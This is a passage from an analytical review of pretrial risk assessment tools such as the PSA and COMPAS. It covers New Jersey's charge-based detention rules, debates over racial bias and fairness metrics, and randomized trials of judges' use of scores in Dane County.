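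Police and prosecutors wanted further changes. In a letter of 7 April, New Jersey Attorney General (2017) passed on their views and asked the courts to consider modifying both the PSA and the framework. According to the letter, the two offices met monthly. That spring the Attorney General also revised the directive to prosecutors so that they would seek detention in more cases. Such meetings and letters are a normal way to run a court system, but they are also what Koepke and Robinson mean by little public scrutiny.

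New Jersey law presumes that most defendants will be released. A court rule had allowed judges to treat a no-release recommendation as prima facie evidence, enough to overcome that presumption unless the defence rebutted it. In *State v. Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court dropped the rule and held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge could not by itself justify detention in an ordinary case.

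Legislators partly restored the rule four years later. *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2022), a directive from the courts' administrative director, describes a law that took effect on 30 June 2022. Pretrial staff must now recommend no release for certain gun crimes that carry mandatory prison terms. If the judge finds probable cause for the charge, that recommendation can again count as prima facie evidence. The presumption of release still applies, and the state must still prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions would be enough.

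Grant's directive adds that no other recommendation against release may count as prima facie evidence. Oddly, this means a recommendation that follows from the highest possible PSA score has less legal force than one that follows from a machine-gun charge, for which the score is irrelevant. Yet both reach the judge as advice from the pretrial services program, under a section of the law about recommendations "obtained using a risk assessment instrument", so a judge or a reporter could easily mistake a choice made by legislators for a statistical finding.

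The newest version came out in November 2024, a month after the state created the crimes of home invasion burglary and residential burglary. A charge of home invasion burglary now leads to a no-release recommendation by itself, and a charge of residential burglary does so if there is also a firearm charge. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) also created a presumption that people charged with either crime get a complaint-warrant, so they will normally go to jail and be scored. The order took effect immediately, before the committee that drafts criminal court rules had proposed an amendment.

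Elected legislators made the 2022 change and prompted the 2024 one, which partly addresses the complaint about scrutiny. But both changes made the framework harsher for the people they covered, so more public involvement in setting the cut-offs will not necessarily lead to more releases.

### What police write at booking

The charge matters so much in these frameworks that the police officer who writes it down can change the recommendation. Suppose a shop guard tells police that the man in the theft example threatened him with a knife, and they book the man for first-degree robbery. The framework recommends no release. A week later a prosecutor watches the security video, sees no knife, and reduces the charge to theft. The man's scores are still 4 and 3, but the framework now recommends a monthly phone call.

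Most of New Jersey's charge rules apply if "any current charge" is on a list. An additional charge can therefore raise the recommendation but never lower it, which gives an officer who wants someone held a reason to add one. A judge or other officer must find probable cause for a complaint-warrant, but that standard is much lower than proof, and they decide before the defence can investigate.

Kristian Lum, Chesa Boudin and Megan Price measured this effect in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (2020), using data from San Francisco's pilot of the PSA. They found that booking charges that had not led to a conviction raised the recommended level of supervision in around 27% of cases.

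That is a large share, and it shows that the recommendation often depended on an accusation that no court ever upheld. It does not mean that police invented the charges in a quarter of cases. Prosecutors drop valid charges when a witness stops cooperating or a defendant pleads guilty to something else, and a charge that ends without a conviction may still have described something dangerous. The figure also concerns recommendations, which judges do not always follow. A county could reduce the reliance on such accusations by having staff redo the recommendation once a prosecutor has reviewed the charges.

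### The same score, different remedies

A framework also depends on the assumption that stricter conditions suit people with higher scores. Consider three people with a failure-to-appear score of 4. One forgets appointments, one has nobody to look after her children, and one plans to leave the state. A text message would help the first, childcare would help the second, and perhaps only an electronic monitor would stop the third. Under the grid, all three would get the same monthly phone call if their rearrest scores also matched.

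Gouldin (2020), in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, worries that reforms centred on better prediction may obscure the judge's duty to manage risk by finding out what a defendant needs and choosing support or conditions to match. Gouldin wants courts to measure needs as well as risks.

In their June 2026 paper, Imai, Shin, Greiner and Halen state this point mathematically. Y(0) is 1 if police would rearrest a person released without cash bail, and 0 if not. Y(1) is defined the same way for that person with cash bail, which may mean jail if the person cannot pay. The two outcomes define the four groups introduced earlier, which Imai and colleagues call safe, preventable, backlash and hopeless. A "triage score" is the set of probabilities that a person belongs to each group.

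A risk score gives only the chance that Y(0) is 1, which combines the preventable and hopeless groups. The invented figures below show how much information this can leave out.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: no rearrest either way | 65% | 55% |
| Preventable: rearrest only without bail | 25% | 5% |
| Backlash: rearrest only with bail | 5% | 15% |
| Hopeless: rearrest either way | 5% | 25% |
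| Total risk without bail | 30% | 30% |
| Total risk with bail | 10% | 40% |

A and B both have a risk of 30% if released, so a risk score would treat them alike. Bail would reduce A's risk by 20 percentage points but raise B's by 10, perhaps because B would lose a job after a week in jail.

To choose between bail and release, a court also has to judge how bad each outcome is. Suppose a rearrest counts as 1 unit of harm, with or without bail, and imposing bail counts as c. The expected harm is 0.30 if the court releases A and c + 0.10 if it sets bail. Bail is therefore the better choice for A only if c is less than 0.20, which is the preventable share minus the backlash share. A court that considers bail a quarter as bad as a rearrest would release both A and B, while one that considers it a tenth as bad would set bail only for A.

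The framework can also include regret, an extra penalty for setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. In the Utah trial data, whether judges did better with the PSA or without it depended on the penalty values that Imai and colleagues chose.

### What the triage groups require

Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, because each person either gets bail or does not. Even a perfect experiment would reveal only the two totals. A's totals of 30% and 10% would also fit a split of 70% safe, 20% preventable, 0% backlash and 10% hopeless.

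Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that losses are additive, meaning that the loss assigned to one outcome does not depend on the other. In the calculation for A, the preventable share minus the backlash share is 20 points under either split, so the court can compare its options without knowing the size of each group. However, the assumption rules out some reasonable moral views. Someone who thinks it is especially wrong for a court to cause a crime would need to know whether A's backlash share is 5% or zero, which no data can show.

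The method also needs assumptions about the judges:

- Among people with the same recorded facts, judges must not choose bail for hidden reasons that also predict rearrest. This is fairly plausible in Utah, where judges decided from files and the researchers obtained the same materials. It would be much less plausible after a live hearing, where a judge might respond to a relative's promise or a defendant's manner.
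- Each kind of defendant must sometimes get each decision. If a framework recommends no release for everyone charged with a certain crime and judges always agree, nobody can learn how those people would have behaved at home.
- One defendant's treatment must not affect another's decision or outcome. In the Utah analysis, whether the judge saw the PSA must also affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. Imai and colleagues used first arrests only, partly to make spillovers between cases less likely.

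Imai and colleagues did not build a triage score for courts to use, and they say that using their framework in practice would require officials to state their values carefully. For now, it is mainly useful for examining existing frameworks. A county that sets bail at a given risk score acts as if everyone with that score would respond to bail in the same way, and most counties have never tested whether they do.

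### Do scores make "dangerousness" look scientific?

Koepke and Robinson's longer-term worry concerns constitutional law. In *Salerno*, the Supreme Court upheld a preventive detention law that it considered narrow. Koepke and Robinson fear that risk scores will make dangerousness look like something experts can measure. Legislators may then find it easier to extend preventive detention, and judges may become less willing to ask whether *Salerno* was right or whether a newer law is as narrow as the one the Court upheld.

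*Pretrial Preventive Detention* (2020), a white paper, reports that by 2019 at least 22 states and the District of Columbia had authorised preventive detention for some serious charges. It describes such detention as a key element of the risk-based systems that a growing number of states adopted as they moved away from money bail.

But the timing doesn't show that the scores were responsible. The District of Columbia and the federal courts had preventive detention decades before the PSA. A state that abolishes money bail loses its informal way of holding people judges consider dangerous, so it may want a law that openly allows detention whether or not it uses scores. New Jersey's changes of 2022 and 2024 relied on lists of charges, not statistics about dangerousness. In *Mercedes*, the state's highest court refused to let a charge-based recommendation decide detention on its own, which is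 the opposite of the deference Koepke and Robinson fear.

Sandra Mayson, a law professor, offers a more basic challenge in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018). Under Mayson's parity principle, the state may restrain a defendant for dangerousness only if it could justify restraining an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. The law presumes both people innocent, and restraint based on a prediction is not punishment for the alleged crime.

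The charge adds nothing to the PSA's two main scores, so staff could calculate them for the theft defendant's neighbour, who has the same age and record but has not been arrested. He would also have a rearrest score of 3. If both men had scores of 6 instead, New Jersey's framework would recommend no release for the defendant, but nobody would suggest jailing the neighbour.

A defender of detention can reply that the two men are not equal in risk. The failure rates come from people who had just been arrested, and an arrest may be a sign that someone is currently committing crimes. That is a fair objection to using the same failure rate for both men, but it doesn't refute the parity principle, which compares people whose risk is the same after counting all the evidence. Some people who face no charge must be as dangerous as some defendants in jail. The principle doesn't cover flight, since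 only a person with a pending case can flee prosecution.

Most people would refuse to detain the neighbour even at a high risk, so accepting parity would mean detaining far fewer defendants for dangerousness. Anyone who rejects parity has to explain why an accusation reduces a person's right to liberty before a court has tested it. *Salerno* does not fully resolve this, because the protections the Court relied on help to establish that the defendant is dangerous but do not justify treating the defendant differently from an equally dangerous neighbour.

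The usual reply to all these worries, that judges were already assessing danger without numbers, is true. Money bail had long let them do so without stating a probability that anyone could dispute. A number can even help the defence, because most people with the violence flag are not arrested for a new violent offence.

The reply refutes the claim that scores introduced dangerousness into bail decisions. It is less effective against the claim that scores make those decisions harder to challenge, because a score, unlike a judge's unwritten instinct, comes with a validation study. Whether the score helps or hurts a defendant depends a good deal on what the report shows. "No Release Recommended" gives a lawyer little to argue with, while "nine in ten people with this flag had no violent arrest" gives the judge reason to ask why this defendant would be the exception.

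## Are the scores racially biased?

People who argue about racial bias in risk scores are often answering different questions. One is whether a score means the same thing for everyone, so that Black and white defendants with a rearrest score of 4, for example, are rearrested equally often. Another is whether Black defendants who would not be rearrested are more likely to get a high score than white defendants who would not be rearrested. A third is whether arrests are a fair record of who commits crimes. An instrument can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

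### ProPublica and Northpointe

The public argument began with COMPAS. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They checked which of them faced new charges over the next two years.

COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but in different ways. It falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it more often labelled white defendants low risk when they went on to reoffend. After ProPublica controlled for criminal history, later offending, age and sex, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score for the risk of any new crime.

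The article opens with two thefts, each of goods worth about $80. An 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record scored 8 out of 10, and a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft. The pair proves little about racial bias, since any instrument this inaccurate will also produce such cases with the races reversed.

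Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong test. It argued that a high score should mean the same chance of reoffending whatever a person's race, and that COMPAS met this standard. Three other researchers, including Christopher Lowenkamp, who co-developed the PSA, reanalysed ProPublica's data and agreed.

The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) sides with Northpointe. Its *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) calls ProPublica's claims "likely in error" and leaves them out of its review of the research. ProPublica did make at least one mistake. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites a later analysis which found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did, making reoffending look more common than it was. But the false positive rate is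 calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so the mistake should have had little effect on ProPublica's main finding.

The pattern also appears outside COMPAS. *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes a risk tool that researchers built from New York City data and never used in court. Its overall accuracy was about the same for each racial and ethnic group, but it was more likely to misclassify Black defendants as high risk than Hispanic or white ones.

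### Why both standards cannot hold

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk and 20% of the rest are arrested again, so the labels mean the same thing in each group. But overall, 40% of group A and 30% of group B are arrested again.

These figures determine the share of each group labelled high risk. If that share is f, then 0.6f + 0.2(1 − f) must equal the group's base rate, so f is 50% in group A and 25% in group B.

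| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, new arrest | 300 | 150 |
| High risk, no new arrest | 200 | 100 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 100 | 150 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 400 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 100/700 = 14% |
| Share of those with a new arrest who were labelled low risk | 100/400 = 25% | 150/300 = 50% |

Among people who stay out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to have been labeled high-risk. Among people who get into trouble, those in group B are twice as likely as those in group A to have been labeled low-risk. This is the pattern ProPublica found, yet the labels satisfy Northpointe's standard exactly.

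The general rule follows from the definitions:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of people labelled high risk who have a new arrest, and m is the share of people with a new arrest whom the instrument had labelled low risk. If v is the same in both groups and p is not, the false positive rate and m cannot both be the same unless the instrument never wrongly labels anyone high risk. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues recount in *The Public Safety Assessment* that several research teams published proofs of this kind soon after the ProPublica article.

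A court could make the false positive rates match, for instance by removing the high-risk label from 286 of the 500 people in group A who have it, chosen at random. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 14%. But then 35% of the people labelled low risk in group A would have a new arrest, compared with 20% in group B, so a judge could no longer read the label the same way for both groups. The instrument would also miss 68% of the people in group A who have a new arrest, compared with 50% in group B.

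Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue that meeting the common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety. To equalise error rates, a court has to release some people who are riskier than others it detains. They say COMPAS scores differ by race partly because Black defendants are more likely to have prior arrests, which help predict new ones.

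Which standard matters more depends on who suffers from a mistake. A judge needs to know what a score implies about the person in court. A defendant who would have returned to court without incident has more reason to care about the false positive rate, because she may be jailed because of crimes other people committed. The economist Megan Stevenson points out that if unequal false positive rates are troubling, they call into question any use of risk to restrict liberty, including when a judge estimates the risk.

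### Race tests of the PSA

ProPublica's data cover reoffending over two years, not what happens before trial. The largest test of a pretrial instrument for racial bias is the Kentucky study by DeMichele and colleagues. About 81% of the released cases in that study involved white defendants and 17% involved Black defendants. The table shows the share who failed at each score.

| Score | Missed court: Black | White | Rearrest: Black | White | Violent rearrest: Black | White |
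|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 13.8% | 8.9% | 11.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 32.4% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| All | 17.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 10.7% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

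The direction of the error depends on the scale. At the two lowest failure-to-appear scores, Black defendants missed court more often than white defendants with the same score, so the scale understated their risk. The violence scale also understated it. The rearrest scale overstated it, because white defendants were rearrested more often at every score. The man arrested for theft in the earlier example has a rearrest score of 3. In Kentucky, 8.9% of Black defendants with that score had a new arrest, compared with 11.4% of white defendants, so a judge who treated the two groups alike would be slightly too hard on the Black defendants.

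The researchers tested for bias with a method that psychologists use for school and employment tests. They fitted a regression that predicted failure from the score alone, then added race, and then let the effect of the score differ by race. If adding race improves the prediction, the same score corresponds to different failure rates for the two groups. If the effect of the score differs by race, the gap between those rates widens, narrows or reverses as scores rise. Adding race improved the prediction on all three scales, but the effect of the score differed by race only for missed court dates.

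In its summary of these results, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research says the PSA predicts rearrest and violent rearrest "equally well" for Black and white people. That is roughly true of the AUCs, but the study reports some predictive bias on all three outcomes.

The study's counts also allow a rough calculation of false positive rates for rearrest. If a score of 5 or 6 counts as high risk, about 14% of Black defendants with no new arrest scored that high, compared with about 9% of such white defendants. The two groups had almost the same base rates for rearrest, so the arithmetic of the previous example explains only part of this gap. The rest arises because Black defendants were rearrested less often than white defendants with the same score.

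### Tests in other places

*Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) lists eight places, including Kentucky, where researchers have tested the PSA for differences by race. The link between score and outcome differed by race for missed court dates in five places, for rearrest in three, and for violent rearrest in none.

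Reviewers describe some of the same studies differently. Zottola and colleagues record differences by race in Fulton County, Georgia, on both the failure-to-appear and rearrest scales, while NAPSA records no racial bias there. NAPSA lists 17 studies of various instruments, 16 of which tested for race, and counts 12 of the 16 as finding no racial bias or disparity. The 12 include the Kentucky study, despite the results above. It is therefore worth checking the failure rates by score before relying on a "yes" or "no" in such a list.

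Part of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. NAPSA calls an instrument biased only if it rates a group as riskier or safer than the group's actual outcomes show. By that standard, ProPublica's finding about false positives could not count as bias. Fulton County's researchers applied a similar test and reported that the PSA did not score people of colour above their actual failure rates. This doesn't rule out that it scored them below those rates.

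A score's accuracy can also depend on race and sex together. In *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, DeMichele, Silver and colleagues calculated PSA scores for 26,336 people released in three counties in 2017 and 2018, before any of the counties used the instrument. They compared Black and white men and women, and in one county Hispanic men and women too. Only 1 of 42 AUC comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. In one county, the failure-to-appear scale had an AUC of 0.60 for Black men and 0.69 for white women. In the same county, the rearrest score separated Black men by risk less well than white men. Black men were rearrested less often than white men at high scores and more often at low scores.

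These results are reassuring, but the researchers counted a difference only if the chance of a false alarm was less than 1 in 1,000. With small groups, a test that strict can easily miss a moderate bias. The counties also appear to be Fulton County and Washington's Pierce and Thurston counties, which had their own validation studies, so this study should not count as three further successes. Arnold Ventures, the successor to the foundation that paid for the PSA, funded the study.

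Results elsewhere are less comfortable:

- In Pennington County, where Native American people make up about 10% of the population and half of the jail, Zottola and colleagues found that both scales predicted outcomes better for white people than for Native American people. Desmarais, one of the three researchers, also led the best-known defence of risk instruments.
- In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, the PSA's failure-to-appear and rearrest scores performed similarly across racial groups, but Severson and Ferguson found that the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants.
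- In San Francisco, the same failure-to-appear score meant different things for different racial groups, and so did the violence flag, according to NAPSA.
- Minnesota's own instrument predicted less well for Black and Native American people. In 2023 a state committee chose a revised version that did not show racial bias in testing.

The Pennington study covered only people released on recognizance whose cases had closed, which left 4,570 of 20,326 cases. Some places cannot run such a test. Severson and colleagues' 2025 statewide New Mexico study had no race or ethnicity data for 64.6% of its sample.

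### What a race test cannot detect

All these tests compare scores with recorded outcomes. If the record is skewed, a skewed score can pass.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 released people, and 200 people in each group commit a crime before trial. Police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest 100 of its offenders, but only 50 of the other group's. An instrument that predicted the resulting rearrest rates of 10% and 5% would be perfectly calibrated, even though both groups offended at the same rate. No test for racial bias based on arrests would detect this problem, however many cases it included.

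The evidence that police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct is strongest for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. Black and white people use marijuana at similar rates, yet police arrest Black people for possessing it about twice as often. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite a meta-analysis which found that police are more likely to arrest a Black suspect than a white one.

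Their case is weaker for violent crime. They argue that Black people's share of violent-crime arrests is larger than their share of convictions, but they compare arrest figures from 2015 with conviction figures from 2006. Prosecutors also drop cases for reasons other than innocence. Violent arrests may therefore be a fairer measure than all arrests, but they are so few that the violence scale is hard to test.

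If arrests are a racially skewed measure of conduct, the Kentucky results need to be read differently. Suppose police there were 1.5 times as likely to arrest a Black defendant as a white one for the same conduct. Black defendants with a score of 3 had a rearrest rate of 8.9%, which would fall to about 6% if they were policed as white defendants were. The actual white rate was 11.4%, so the score would be much harsher on Black defendants than the test suggests. On the violence scale, the same correction would lower the Black rate at level 3 from 1.8% to 1.2%, close to the white rate of 1.1%, and the scale would barely understate Black defendants' risk. The 1.5 figure is invented, and nobody has measured the actual disparity for people on pretrial release in Kentucky.

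Policing also affects the inputs. A pending charge can add more to the PSA's rearrest total than any other item, and it may rest only on an arrest, although DeMichele and colleagues credit the PSA with counting convictions rather than arrests or charges.

Police don't decide who misses court, and the court records missed dates directly, although a judge's choice to issue a warrant can still affect the count. But if people in one group are more likely to lack a car, childcare or a job that gives them the morning off, they will in fact miss court more often, and an accurate score will reflect that difference in circumstances.

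Adjusting the scores to mean the same thing for Black and white defendants could do harm. In Kentucky, Black defendants with a failure-to-appear score of 1 missed court at a rate between those of white defendants with scores of 2 and 3, so a developer would have to raise the scores of the Black defendants with the cleanest records. Under many local grids, a higher score brings closer supervision, but these defendants may need a lift to court instead. For Pennington County, Zottola and colleagues suggest that if officials use the failure-to-appear score at all, they should use it only to offer voluntary help with getting to court.

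### Is the score at fault, or the past?

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Sandra Mayson, the law professor who proposed the parity principle, argues that the main problem is prediction itself. Any forecast uses the past as a guide to the future. If arrests and convictions have fallen unequally by race, a forecast by either a formula or a judge will carry that inequality forward. Mayson therefore doubts that deleting inputs linked to race or equalising error rates will achieve much. Abolishing the scores would not solve the problem either, because judges would still predict from the same records, less visibly. Mayson would rather courts respond to high risk by offering support where they now impose detention.

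This explains why the same dispute recurs with every new instrument, but it only partly answers the tests above. If a scale works for white people but barely works for Native American people, developers can try to fix that without first undoing past inequality. Some records are also more skewed than others. An instrument that gave no points for old drug convictions would still reflect past inequality, but probably less of it.

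*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull, 2021) addresses the selective labels problem, which most tests for racial bias do not. If judges detain Black and white defendants by different standards, comparing the defendants they released can hide discrimination or falsely suggest it.

Like Kleinberg's study, theirs compares lenient and strict judges in New York City, where cases reach judges more or less at random. The researchers estimate what the rate of pretrial misconduct would be for each race if a judge released everyone, based on how the rate changes from stricter to more lenient judges. They use these estimates to test whether an algorithm treats Black and white defendants differently when their potential for misconduct is the same. They found that a machine-learning model discriminated against Black defendants in this sense, even though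 its data did not include race.

The result shows that leaving race out of the inputs does not guarantee equal treatment. But no judge releases everyone, so the estimate depends on extending a trend beyond the data. The estimate also concerns a more complex model than the PSA. The method accounts for the missing outcomes of people in jail, but it still relies on recorded misconduct and so does not correct for unequal policing.

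### Do models amplify the bias?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make the stronger claim that models like COMPAS repeat the bias in their data and make it worse. They first estimate, using several methods for matching or weighting similar people, that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%. They then train a logistic regression on the data and compare how often each group gets a high-risk label. In the original data, people who are not Black get the label 0.48 times as often as Black people. In the model's predictions the ratio is 0.37, which is further from equality.

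From this they argue that fairness need not reduce public safety. Forcing a model to treat the groups alike makes it worse at predicting arrests, but arrests are a biased measure of crime, so the change may only remove an error. They say the public loses no safety if the correction is no larger than the bias in arrests.

That last argument is sound within its limits and is a fair reply to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who use arrests to measure the downside of fairness. The evidence for amplification is much weaker, because the "dataset" in this part of the study consists of COMPAS's own scores. The appendix lists the score, from 1 to 10, as the outcome, so the regression predicts COMPAS scores. The comparison shows that these predictions have a wider racial gap than the scores do, but not that the scores have a wider gap than the arrest records behind them.

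An imitation might also exaggerate the racial gap in scores. Suppose that 60% of younger people and 40% of older people have high scores, and that 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants are younger. Then 52% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants have high scores. A model that uses only age and must give each person the more likely label will label all the younger people high risk and none of the older people, so 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants get the high-risk label. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 20 because the model turns a probability into a yes or no. The PSA's tables of failure rates don't do this, although a local grid with a sharp cutoff can have a similar effect.

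The estimate that race raises scores by 12% to 19% also has problems. The article describes it as controlling for criminal history, but the appendix lists variables such as age, sex, marital status, custody status and recommended level of supervision, and none for past arrests or convictions. If Black defendants in the data had longer records, for whatever reason, the estimate would attribute the effect of those records to race. The 60,789 observations are also split evenly between scores for missing court, reoffending and violence. This suggests that each person assessed appears about three times, which would make the results look more precise than they are.

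The article's main text classifies scores of 6 and above as high risk, but its appendix starts the high-risk category at 5. The article also attributes 20.58% of the final bias to the model, but that figure is the increase relative to the original bias, which is about 17% of the final bias.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested their models against records of who reoffended within two years. Their counts imply that the version with equal labelling rates called about 98% of Black people and 99% of everyone else low risk, so it achieved equality by hardly distinguishing between people. Compared with the ordinary model, it gave a low-risk label to 190 more people who were recorded as reoffending, 143 of them Black. This would do the public no harm only if nearly all of those 190 records reflected biased policing instead of crime, and the article has no data that could establish that.

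A milder version, which aimed to equalise error rates, did better. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 69% for Black people and rose from 80% to 82% for everyone else. Accuracy here means agreement with COMPAS's labels, so we can't tell from these figures how many crimes either version would have missed.

They also cite an argument that does not depend on these estimates. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and three co-authors point out that many models can usually predict an outcome about equally well, and that some have smaller racial gaps than others. They conclude that developers should have to look for the models with smaller gaps. Such a search can succeed, as it did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A 2020 study found that the county's failure-to-appear scale was miscalibrated by race and sex, and the county adopted a revised version that largely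 corrected the problem.

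## What changes when a judge sees the score?

A risk score has no effect until a judge acts on it, and judges are free to ignore it. In the theft example, New Jersey's grid recommends releasing the man with a monthly phone call. The score makes no difference if the judge would have released him anyway or is determined to detain him. Even if it changes the judge's mind, the man may behave as he would have otherwise. An instrument can therefore rank people well without changing how many are in jail or how many commit crimes. Its effects can also be uneven if judges follow it more for some groups than for others.

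Studies that compare scores with outcomes can't detect any of this. The most direct test is to show judges the score in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School has run such trials of the PSA. Arnold Ventures funded the PSA and, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge, part of this research. The results have mostly been disappointing for the PSA, so there is little sign that the funding biased them in its favour.

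### The Dane County trial

The first trial assigned cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated PSA scores for all of them but gave the judge the report only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not choose which group a case went into.

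At the first appearance, the judge (in Dane County, a court commissioner) chose between cash bail and a signature bond, Wisconsin's name for release on recognizance. Wisconsin has no commercial bondsmen, so a defendant given cash bail had to deposit the full amount. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

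The first year's data cover 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study. The judge gave a signature bond to 705 of 943 people without seeing the PSA, and to 705 of 948 after seeing it. A breakdown in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) shows that the judge did not ignore the reports, even though these counts match. The table shows the share of people given cash bail under each recommendation from the county's grid.

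| Recommendation | Cash bail without the PSA | Cash bail with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Seeing the recommendation moved the judge towards it, to stricter decisions in some cases and more lenient ones in others, and the two shifts cancelled out. Decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 76% when the judge had.

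*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report, found the same modest shift over the whole trial. Among people with a rearrest score of 5, 58% got a signature bond without the PSA and 45% got one with it. The share given bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%, which accounts for most of the difference.

These changes had no detectable effect on missed court dates, rearrests, violent rearrests, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. The rearrest rate was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it.

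### Did rearrests go up?

A later analysis complicates this result slightly. In *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility*, Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) use data on 4,445 people in Dane County and include their second and third arrests. Their counts for first arrests give these rates:

| Outcome after first arrest | Without the PSA (2,235 people) | With the PSA (2,210 people) |
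|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 21.1% | 20.9% |
| Rearrest | 29.2% | 31.7% |
| Violent rearrest | 8.2% | 8.5% |

The 2.5-point gap in rearrests falls just short of statistical significance. Jiang and colleagues then estimated that the total number of new crimes per person would be higher if the judge always received the PSA than if the judge never did, and this difference was statistically significant.

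The 2.5-point gap in rearrests doesn't establish that the PSA causes crime. Jiang and colleagues estimated eight effects for each of three outcomes, and this was the only one of the 24 that was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in that many tests. But the figures also offer little hope that the PSA reduces crime. A simple margin of error for the gap runs from about zero to 5 points more rearrests, a range that includes almost no reduction.

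The missed-court figures are less reliable. Among the 1,891 people in the first year's data, 29% missed court according to the 2020 paper, but only 18% did according to Ben-Michael and colleagues, who describe their version of the data as only slightly updated. The researchers may have changed what counted as a missed court date.

### Women, men and race

In the first year's data, the PSA may have affected decisions about women and men differently. Without the PSA, 79% of women and 74% of men got a signature bond, compared with 84% of women and 72% of men with it. In a more detailed analysis, Imai and colleagues found signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men it rated as risky. This would widen an existing gap, since the judge already required cash bail from women less often.

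But only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, and a 5-point difference in a group that small could easily be chance. There were also weak signs that violent rearrests rose among women when the judge had the PSA.

The differences by race were even smaller. The share of non-white people who got a signature bond went from 73% to 74%, and the share of white people from 77% to 75%. The final report confirms that the PSA had no clear effect on racial fairness. This was a disappointment for Dane County, which had begun looking into risk instruments partly because of racial disparities, but the trial also doesn't support critics' fear that the scores would make those disparities worse.

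### Judge, algorithm or both?

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether a judge alone, a judge with the PSA, or the PSA alone makes better decisions. They counted it as a mistake to set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble.

Cases of unnecessary bail are hard to count because of the selective labels problem. But random assignment still makes it possible to compare the two groups, because each should contain about the same share of people who would be safe to release. If the judge correctly releases more of them in one group, that group must have fewer cases of unnecessary bail.

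The 2020 counts for rearrest show how this works:

- Without the PSA, 52.4% of people got a signature bond and had no new arrest. With it, 53.1% did. Unnecessary bail must therefore have fallen by 0.7 percentage points.
- Without the PSA, 22.4% got a signature bond and had a new arrest. With it, 21.3% did. Mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points.

Mistakes fell by about 1.7 points in total (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding), which is well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement for any outcome.

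The judge made every decision in this trial, so the PSA's performance on its own can only be estimated within a range. The records show what people did when the judge gave them a signature bond despite the grid's recommendation of cash bail, but not what people would have done on a recommended signature bond when the judge set cash bail instead. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had, and found that following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions, especially for non-white people.

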